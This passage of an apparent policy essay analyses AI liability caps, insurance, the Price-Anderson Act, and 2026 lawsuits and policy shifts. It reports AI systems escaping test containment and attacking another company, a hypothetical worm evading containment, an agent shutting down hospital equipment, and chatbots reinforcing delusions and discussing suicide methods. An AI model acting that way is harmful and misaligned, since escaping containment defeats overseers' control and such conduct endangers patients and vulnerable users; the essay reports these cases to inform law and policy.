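The worry about unpaid victims is better founded. The $20 billion developer in the previous section couldn't pay for a $1 trillion loss, so bankruptcy already caps what victims can collect. If the law capped the developer's liability at $50 billion and required it to insure for that amount, victims would get $30 billion more than under unlimited liability. With a $500 million cap, they would get $19.5 billion less. Whether a cap helps victims therefore depends on how it compares with the developer's wealth and whether anyone guarantees payment.

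### What makes a risk insurable

Insurance works well for house fires. If an insurer covers 10,000 houses worth $200,000 each, and each has a 1 percent chance of burning down in a given year, it can expect about 100 fires and $20 million in claims a year. If the fires are independent, there will almost never be more than 130, so $26 million is nearly always enough. But if the houses stand in one dry forest and burn together or not at all, the insurer faces a single $2 billion loss about once a century. Claims still average $20 million a year, but the insurer needs access to the full $2 billion from the first day, and investors charge for tying up that much money.

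*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists independence as one of six conditions for insurability. The others are that losses happen by chance, that insurers can estimate their odds and size, that losses have an upper limit, that both sides can accept the premium, and that the customer doesn't cause the loss on purpose or grow careless once insured.

AI catastrophes meet most of these conditions poorly. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. One defect could therefore produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The odds are also hard to estimate. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but there are none for AI catastrophes, and even last year's claims for other AI losses come from much weaker products, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete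 alone doubles roughly every four months. The loss also has no obvious limit. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could just about manage a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, but they put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. Finally, the loss isn't a matter of chance if a terrorist uses a model to start an epidemic.

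A risk can fail to meet some of these criteria and still be partly insurable. Nuclear insurers had hardly any accidents to learn from, so they relied on engineering models and sent their own inspectors to the plants. Insurers could similarly test an AI model before setting a premium, though nobody yet knows how well such tests predict disasters.

### Exclusions and new policies

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers often paid for AI losses under policies they had written for other risks. They now want to stop. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injuries and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, which the form defines as a trained model that can create content such as text or code, according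 to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*

Verisk also offers two narrower exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). One excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, and the other only harm from a company's products and completed work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators to approve their use of the exclusions, but that it was too early to know how many would adopt them. By November the exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies too, according to Lucas (2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,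 Marsh CEO Says*).

Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against models losing accuracy. Armilla launched AI liability cover with backing from the Lloyd's of London market in April 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) emerged that July. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers advertise cover for problems such as false answers and deepfake fraud, but that conventional private insurance doesn't cover a failure at a model provider that affects many customers. The study relied mostly on public descriptions, so the policies may pay for less than advertised.

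The cover available is small compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger AI insurance market, but the paper also says governments would have to provide most of the cover for the worst disasters.

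Insurers' new AI exclusions are weak evidence that developers need a cap on liability. Many of them will apply to businesses that use AI, such as a factory or a law firm, and are little guide to whether anyone would insure the developer. Insurers also excluded hacking from ordinary policies about twenty years ago and then built a large separate market for cyber insurance.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

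The Price-Anderson Act sets out who pays when a nuclear accident harms the public. The first money comes from private insurance. The owner of each plant must carry $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers will sell. The premium averages about $1.5 million a year per site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors.)

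If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This second layer comes to about $15 billion. The owners pay their share only after an accident, even if it happened at another company's plant.

A 5 percent surcharge can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million, bringing the total from both layers to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to give the victims more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

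After a $10 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would pay $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. Because the Act limits the owners' payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, the last of the money would arrive in the fifth year. After a $100 billion accident, the industry would pay $16.3 billion, and the victims would have to ask Congress for the other $83.7 billion.

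No accident has reached the second layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They quickly gave evacuated families money for living expenses, but the last lawsuits didn't end until 2003.

### What reactor owners gave in return

Nuclear plant owners accept all liability to the public for an accident, even one that a supplier caused. After a severe release of radiation, they must waive most of their legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Because every owner might have to pay for an accident at another owner's plant, each has a financial reason to care how the others run theirs.

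Licensing matters even more. Nobody may build or operate a commercial reactor without the NRC's permission. The agency reviews the design and the site, keeps inspectors at operating plants and can order a reactor to shut down. After Three Mile Island it also made owners insure the cleanup of their own sites, and the minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion per site. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the agency proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules in July 2026. The proposal would change how companies get a license, but they would still need one.

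Congress required nuclear operators to hold licenses three years before it capped their liability, so the cap protected an industry that was already closely supervised. No American agency licenses frontier AI models. A law that copied only the cap would limit AI developers' liability without requiring them to be licensed.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

In 2002 Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, told senators that Price-Anderson was not a federal subsidy because the price of electricity includes the cost of the insurance. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in Regulation (2002) that the price includes only the cost of insurance up to the cap. He argued that the protection above the cap has value every year, just as a driver gains if someone else pays for his car insurance, whether or not he crashes. Heyes is right, but the size of the subsidy is much harder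 to establish.

A 1990 study put the value of the cap on nuclear liability as high as $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and a co-author corrected an error and got about a tenth of that, but Heyes later called both estimates unreliable because they assumed that insurers knew the true odds of an accident. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated only about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant, and found that even a tenfold increase would add only about 1 percent to that cost. However, it expected an accident causing $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year. The $600,000 either includes other accidents or is a mistake. Nobody has comparable estimates of how often an AI model will cause a catastrophe, so the value of a liability cap for developers could be trivial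 or enormous.

Critics also say the nuclear cap is too low. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Earth Track, which studies energy subsidies, calculates that liabilities in Japan are more than 15 times the largest American insurance pool. It also points out that owners would pay their shares over about six years, which makes the money worth less than it appears.

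### Vaccines and guns

In 1986 Congress protected vaccine makers as well, though they faced many separate claims rather than one enormous loss. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven two of its three American manufacturers out of the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires injured people to bring their claims to a special federal program before they can sue a manufacturer. They don't have to prove fault, and for certain injuries that appear soon after vaccination, the program presumes the vaccine caused them. Awards have totaled more than $5 billion and are funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. In exchange, victims lost some rights. The program pays $250,000 for a death and at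 most $250,000 for pain and suffering. People who reject its decision can still sue over a contaminated batch, for example, but *Bruesewitz* held that they can't claim the vaccine should have had a safer design. Manufacturers also need the Food and Drug Administration's approval before they sell a vaccine, and the act requires doctors to report certain adverse reactions.

Gun makers gave up much less. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 bars most suits against manufacturers and dealers over crimes committed with guns, and it ended suits that were already in court. The act gave victims no fund or insurance, and they can still sue only in a few situations, such as when a company caused the harm by knowingly breaking a law on selling or marketing guns. Families of children murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School used that exception against Remington, whose insurers settled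 for $73 million in 2022. But in 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's attempt to use it against American manufacturers.

The 2005 law did require dealers to supply a lock or other safety device with most handguns. Gun makers and dealers already needed federal licenses, but no federal agency has to approve a gun's design as safe before sale, and Congress has kept the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns. Supporters of the law mainly argued that companies shouldn't pay for other people's crimes, so it is a poor precedent for capping liability for losses that nobody can insure. Illinois's SB 3444, like the 2005 law, offered immunity without a fund.

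The table applies each law's rules to the hospital break-in from earlier sections, except that a criminal directs the agent. The developer was careless but broke no statute, and 120 deaths caused $600 million in damages.

| Rules for AI developers copied from | What the families receive | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Up to $600 million, if a court holds the developer responsible | The developer |
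| Price-Anderson | $600 million | Insurers pay $500 million and all developers share the rest |
| The vaccine program | $30 million | Buyers of AI services, through a tax |
| The gun law | Nothing from the developer | The families |

### Trout's proposal for developers

Cristian Trout, who now works at AIUC, adapted the nuclear rules to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024). His rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable. Its liability would also be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer and not its customers or suppliers. Exclusivity would reduce litigation and keep insurers from paying for one accident under many policies. Liability would be capped well above what the developer could be expected to pay by itself, and the developer would have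 to carry insurance.

The example of the $20 billion developer with a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm shows what this might achieve. If the cap were $50 billion, a fair premium would be $50 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $25 million, so it would buy one that cost $15 million. It had no reason to do so under strict liability alone. It still wouldn't buy one that cost $100 million. With a cap of $200 billion, the saving would be $100 million, and the developer would break even on that safeguard.

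Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly lead them to scale back their work. He would be right only if developers with a $200 billion cap had already taken every useful precaution. In this example they would not have, because the safeguard prevents $500 million of expected harm and so is worth buying even at $400 million, yet a developer with that cap would refuse. A more immediate difficulty is that private insurers can offer perhaps a tenth of $200 billion, so other developers or the government would have to guarantee the rest.

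In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government cover the losses that insurers can't and charge developers according to their risk. Some of the fees would return to the industry to fund safety research. He prefers this to Gabriel Weil's proposal for extra damages after smaller accidents, because it would mean fewer lawsuits and give developers a clearer idea of which risks to reduce. Trout's plan depends on accurate pricing, though, and the government would have to estimate the same very uncertain probabilities that make Weil's damages hard to calculate.

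### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by charging risky customers more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. But insurers sometimes set prices too low to win business, or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard.

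He answers that there must be a problem for insurers to correct, such as companies that can't pay for the harm they might do, cut corners to beat competitors or are too optimistic about their own products. He thinks such problems are most likely with catastrophes that injure people who aren't customers, because customers can punish a company for a bad product by leaving. Insurers also have to be able to influence the company, which depends on the kind of risk, the kind of customer and how much the insurers compete with one another.

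Trout recommends a single specialized insurer for frontier AI, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). The law would require a few large developers to buy cover for catastrophes only. It would also stop a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned, since that would amount to insuring itself. He thinks a requirement to insure against every kind of AI accident would work less well. A single insurer could pay for safety research and insist on precautions because it would have no rivals to undercut it.

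The nuclear industry's experience is somewhat encouraging. Members of its mutual insurer must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the NRC, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive. But most American utilities of that era had local monopolies and lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and might hide problems from an insurer that their rivals partly owned. Trout himself doesn't think insurance can fully replace regulation.

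### Who pays above the cap

One objection to a cap is that it leaves the largest losses with the public. Bankruptcy does too, and the public bears less under a fully insured cap that exceeds the developer's wealth. The objection is much stronger for a developer whose wealth exceeds the cap. If a developer could raise $300 billion by selling its assets, a $50 billion cap would deprive victims of up to $250 billion. A cap that rose with a developer's wealth would avoid this. Trout and colleagues also discuss making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer can't.

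A liability cap also weakens the incentive to prevent losses above it. Heyes makes this point about nuclear power in *Regulation* and concludes that the burden of preventing the worst accidents falls on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reactor owners have another strong reason to avoid a meltdown, because it would destroy a plant worth billions of dollars. An AI model would still work after helping someone start an epidemic, although its developer might not be allowed to sell it.

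If the public is going to bear the largest losses, it can reasonably ask for something in return before a disaster, such as fees, security requirements or the power to inspect. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit so far, according to Trout and colleagues. They contrast it with the federal program that has supported terrorism insurance since shortly after the September 11 attacks, which they call a straight subsidy. There is some evidence of moral hazard in that program.

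In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether governments should use public money to support private AI risks at all. Vaccines protect people who never take them, which helps justify a public scheme. Much of the gain from a frontier model, however, may go to its developer and paying customers. Some uses of AI, such as medical research, could benefit nearly everyone, but a cap would cover the developer's most profitable products on the same terms unless Congress limited it to particular uses.

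## The argument that the dangers are speculative and existing law is enough

A cap on catastrophic losses matters only if a catastrophe could happen, and many opponents of AI rules doubt that one could. They say the feared disasters are science fiction, so rules against them would impose burdens without any benefit. They often add that if AI does cause harm, existing accident, consumer and criminal law will deal with it.

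A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone who expects disasters might still trust lawsuits to make developers careful, and someone who finds a machine takeover absurd might still want new rules about chatbots and children.

### Who calls the danger imaginary

In 2015 Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Marc Andreessen, in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", arguing that a machine isn't alive and wants nothing. He also complained that people who feared this had no testable hypothesis. In October 2024 Yann LeCun told the Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

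President Trump went further on September 14, 2026, writing that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a hoax (quoted in The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He compared the fear to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the alarm, and that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election.

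Most of these remarks are about machines that turn against people. Andreessen's point that AI has no desires does not address the risk that a terrorist will use a model to design a pathogen. It also does not address the hospital example, in which the repair agent shut down patients' equipment without hating them. The main safety bills are largely about these two kinds of harm.

### What a tiny probability can justify

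The sceptics are right that a small probability, multiplied by a large enough disaster, can justify almost any rule. Suppose there is a one in 10 million chance that a model will kill all 8 billion people, which is 800 expected deaths. At $5 million per death, the figure used in the hospital example, a rule that removed the risk would be worth $4 billion. If the chance is one in 10 billion, the same rule is worth $4 million. No test can tell these two probabilities apart, so supporters of a rule can choose the higher one and opponents the lower. The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy, because there might be a one in 10 million chance that a model delayed by the rule would have stopped a plague that kills everyone.

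Some past warnings also look excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model far weaker than current chatbots, partly because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Safety advocates reply that waiting for proof of a danger is bad policy when the first proof may be a disaster. Regulators can learn about car brakes from crashes because each crash is small and there are many of them. If the first proof that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is an epidemic, regulators will learn of the danger only after people have died. Lawsuits have the same weakness when no smaller accidents come first, as Gabriel Weil concedes in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

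This reply is a reason to look for evidence early, but it can't justify every precaution, since it applies equally to any imaginable disaster. Researchers can break some fears into steps they can check, such as whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions and whether novices who use it do better than novices with a search engine. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a future model would try to kill everyone.

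It also matters how much a rule would sacrifice. If a $1 million test of whether a model can help people make biological weapons finds nothing, the developer has spent $1 million and the sceptics have gained some evidence. A ban on training larger models would forgo an unknown number of medical and commercial benefits, so it needs a much stronger case. The objection that the dangers are speculative is therefore reasonable against a ban but poor against compulsory testing, because testing is how people would find out whether the dangers are real.

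### Mythos and the change in official statements

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws.

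According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks. After the announcement, the White House issued an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. Senior officials even considered compulsory licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support a federal framework for frontier AI.

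On June 12 the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. A later version, Fable 5.2, was on sale by November. The Commerce Department imposed the controls, although its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally sounded sceptical about AI safety.

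Bullock, who favours safety legislation, points out that officials had to improvise with powers Congress never designed for frontier AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. This should also trouble opponents of regulation, because existing law let the government stop a release without giving the company a published standard to meet or a hearing.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Lau and colleagues report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed. Two days later Trump called the danger a hoax, but before the month ended he signed a safety accord with the companies. Official opinion changed so often in 2026 that it is poor evidence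 about the danger.

### From security flaws to mass deaths

The events of 2026 make it hard to call AI cyberattacks science fiction. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a model under test writes a computer worm that gets past the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company. The real attack did much less damage than the hypothetical worm, but the failure of containment was similar.

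An attacker who wants to kill many people through a computer has to turn a security flaw into a working break-in, reach equipment that lives depend on, and defeat the backups and the staff who would notice. None of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 killed anyone. Skill at finding flaws also helps defenders repair them, and Anthropic presented its April findings as part of a project to secure critical software. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly hospitals and utilities install the repairs, and many of them are slow to do so.

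Mythos is even weaker evidence about biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory work. More relevant evidence comes from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training make such weapons. That uncertainty is a fair reason to keep testing, but it doesn't show that the model can provide such help.

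Coxon and Amodei know far more about unreleased models than most of their critics do, so their alarm deserves some weight. But they were forecasting what later systems might do, and other experts with long experience, such as LeCun, forecast the opposite. What they report is good evidence for rules about containment and computer security, but the probability of mass deaths remains about as uncertain as before.

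### Ordinary law applies by default

The claim that existing law is enough starts from a sound legal point. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter, calls tort law, which covers accidents, "an ambient legal phenomenon". It applies unless a statute removes it, and no statute exempts software in general.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), the fullest guide for developers, reaches the same conclusion. It finds that developers already have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, even if legislatures never pass an AI law. Courts also treat common industry practice as strong evidence of what reasonable care requires. The developer in the hospital example skipped a test that most of its competitors ran, so it would face a serious risk of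 liability under existing law.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, while Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* criticizes negligence law for being based on too narrow a question. Though they want very different reforms, both describe negligence as the only kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Judges and legislators are also adapting the law. The American Law Institute is drafting *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The Principles will build on existing accident law, but courts won't have to follow them. In 2025 California barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI had acted autonomously, and it gave some people injured by companion chatbots a new right to sue. Those statutes suggest that legislators saw gaps in existing law.

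### Strangers, causes and financial losses

A developer owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it and have never used the model. Liability is less certain when a user directly causes the harm. The RAND primer says most American courts would hold a company liable for carelessly enabling a foreseeable wrong, but some require the wrong to be especially foreseeable, and others reject such claims even then. It predicts that states will disagree about AI misuse as they have about guns.

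The sceptics' two claims, that the danger is imaginary and that the courts can handle it, also conflict over foreseeability. Negligence law generally covers only harm that a reasonable company would have foreseen. If a court accepted that AI catastrophes were science fiction, it would have a reason to rule that the developer couldn't have foreseen one, and the victims would lose. The second claim therefore depends on judges rejecting the first. They might well reject it, since developers publish their own lists of catastrophic risks. Yao notes a related problem with AI agents, which may cause harm in a way that the user didn't choose and the developer didn't specifically foresee.

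Causation is harder to prove for some harms than for others. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network, the agent's logs may record every command. But if a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and so may have no reason to sue the developer.

Existing law gives the least help to people who lose only money or suffer only distress. Suppose a careless developer's AI agent shuts down a payment network for two days without damaging any equipment, and 1,000 shops each lose $20,000 in sales. In most states, the shops probably couldn't recover that $20 million through a negligence suit. California's highest court ruled in 2019 that a gas company had no duty to protect the income of businesses that lost customers during an enormous gas leak near Los Angeles.

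Ramakrishnan gives two examples in which he thinks established negligence doctrine would make nobody liable, even if the developer was careless. In one, a company's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. In the other, a chatbot talks to a child in a highly sexualized way and causes severe distress. He would have courts close this gap by recognizing a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

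He also proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction. The hospital families could then get their case to a jury by showing that the agent broke into the network, without first paying an expert to explain which test the developer had skipped.

Liability law also has problems that matter more for an epidemic than for a single injured patient. After a disaster in many states, a developer might face suits under dozens of different bodies of law. Some judges limit liability because the total would be enormous, and a final judgment can take years or decades. Most suits settle first, so courts get few chances to clarify the rules.

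For these reasons, some of the lawyers with the highest opinion of negligence law don't think it is enough. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage a developer from investigating new dangers, because whatever it finds may become evidence against it. He concludes that regulation before harm occurs is "urgently required". But regulation might not work well either. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe the effectiveness of legal and policy measures against catastrophic harms from AI as uncertain, and they surveyed 24 experts to find the most promising measures.

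### Families' suits over chatbots

The suits so far mostly concern the deaths of individual users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. News outlets had reported no verdict by early December 2026.

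The Raines' main legal difficulty is showing that OpenAI caused their son's suicide. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act rather than the result of someone else's carelessness, though they make exceptions. OpenAI can also argue that he was already ill. His parents can answer that a company whose chatbot talks to millions of teenagers should expect some of them to be suicidal and design the chatbot accordingly.

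Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on a single day in November 2025. In December an executor sued over the death of a Connecticut woman killed by her son, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that she was conspiring against him. The case directly tests the duty to strangers, because the woman who died wasn't the one using the chatbot. If the allegations are true, the court will have to decide whether OpenAI should have foreseen that a delusional user might attack the person he was writing about.

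The Character.AI cases have gone further but resolved less of the law. The January 2026 settlement covered five suits from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York, including Megan Garcia's. The families avoided a trial, and Garcia's case showed other plaintiffs that such a claim can survive an early motion to dismiss. But the cases ended before a jury could decide whether the chatbot caused a death or an appeals court could decide whether it was a product.

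### States' suits under consumer law

State consumer protection laws avoid some of these problems. An attorney general can usually win penalties for deceptive statements without proving that they injured a particular person, so causation matters less. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, also naming Altman as a defendant. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the suit accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. The defendants moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back, according to a September report by Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

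On September 28, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary order that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026; Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Uthmeier says the company is unable to regulate its own technology properly (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). News outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

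If the court granted the whole request, it would show that existing law can be used to block frontier models. A county judge without technical staff would have to decide which guardrails were independent and good enough, and people who oppose a federal licensing agency would be unlikely to prefer that. If the court refused the part about new models, the refusal would suggest that consumer law can't replace a safety regulator.

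Eight more attorneys general filed separate suits on October 14. They represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing.

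The states' complaints also cover agents that broke into other companies' systems. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's claim, still unproven, that OpenAI's conduct has produced "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Idaho, which has a Republican attorney general, made the claim a month after a Republican president called such fears a hoax.

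The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want limits on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI answers that it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. It also says its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July attack. The allegations may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections didn't work as intended.

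Consumer law can get results, but slowly. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for children, which resolved claims by nearly every state. Forty-two attorneys general had joined the litigation in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading AI model. Three years is a long time to wait for a remedy when the technology changes this quickly. Consumer law also applies only when a company has treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, so it is poorly suited to a developer that makes no promises about safety, or one whose unreleased model escapes from a laboratory.

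Criminal law is no better suited to that last case, since prosecutors often have to prove that somebody intended the break-in.

### Who holds both views

Andreessen comes closest to holding both that the dangers are speculative and that existing law is enough. He dismissed extinction as a category error and, in the same essay, argued that hacking the Pentagon and making a bioweapon are already crimes. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, would leave injury claims to state courts but wants those courts to presume that the user is responsible for what a model produces. That presumption would change existing law in developers' favour, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough.

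Ng and LeCun doubt that an AI takeover is a real danger, but they have called for rules about how people use AI, and those rules might well require new laws. The Trump administration has taken too many different positions to classify. Trump calls the danger a hoax, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that liability is the best guarantee of safety, and the Commerce Department restricted a model because of what it could do.

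OpenAI currently holds neither view. On September 9 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That position is consistent with OpenAI's argument in court that ChatGPT is not a product. But if the court agrees with that argument, existing law will cover less than those who consider it sufficient suppose.

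A company can argue that existing law is enough and ask for exemptions from new rules without contradicting itself. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot laws that exempt some of their key products. Asking to be excused from negligence law does conflict with the argument that existing law is enough, because that argument relies largely on the threat of negligence suits.

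Asking for immunity is also hard to reconcile with the belief that catastrophe is imaginary. Illinois's SB 3444 offered immunity only for disasters. If a developer worth $20 billion put the annual chance of a disaster at one in 10 million, the immunity would save it at most $2,000 a year in expected damages, too little to justify lobbying for it. The developer might still want immunity because it fears that a jury would wrongly blame its model for a disaster, but a company with that fear doesn't think existing law works well.

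## The argument that state laws form an unworkable patchwork

Some people who accept that AI needs new rules still object to states writing them. Developers sell the same model everywhere in the country, so fifty legislatures could impose fifty sets of duties on one product. A developer may have to withdraw the model from some states if the duties conflict, and even if they only differ, it has to pay lawyers and staff to keep track of them. These critics conclude that Congress should set one standard and override the states.

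People with different aims make this argument. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that President Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and that his order a month later called for a "minimally burdensome" one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan wanted a national standard partly so that more people would benefit from safety rules. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

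Another version of the argument doesn't depend on state laws conflicting. A developer usually trains a model once for the whole country, so a California rule about training also shapes the model used in Texas, where people can't vote for California's legislators. That is a fair reason to want Congress to set the rules, but it doesn't show what those rules should be.

### Overriding the states with and without a replacement

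Congress could preempt state laws with or without a federal replacement. If it overrode every state law that requires developers to publish safety plans, and required the same plans itself, developers would have one set of duties instead of several. Preemption without a replacement would also end the differences between states, but it would leave frontier developers with no state or federal duty to publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents, because no federal statute currently requires either.

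Supporters of a moratorium, a temporary ban on state rules, say it would give Congress time to write a good law. It would also remove much of the pressure to write one. A growing number of state rules gives developers a reason to accept federal ones, and they would have little reason to do so if the alternative were no rules.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is an example of preemption with a replacement. It overrides local rules on frontier developers, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, so the state's legislators evidently accept the patchwork argument against city and county rules. But the same law gives developers statewide duties.

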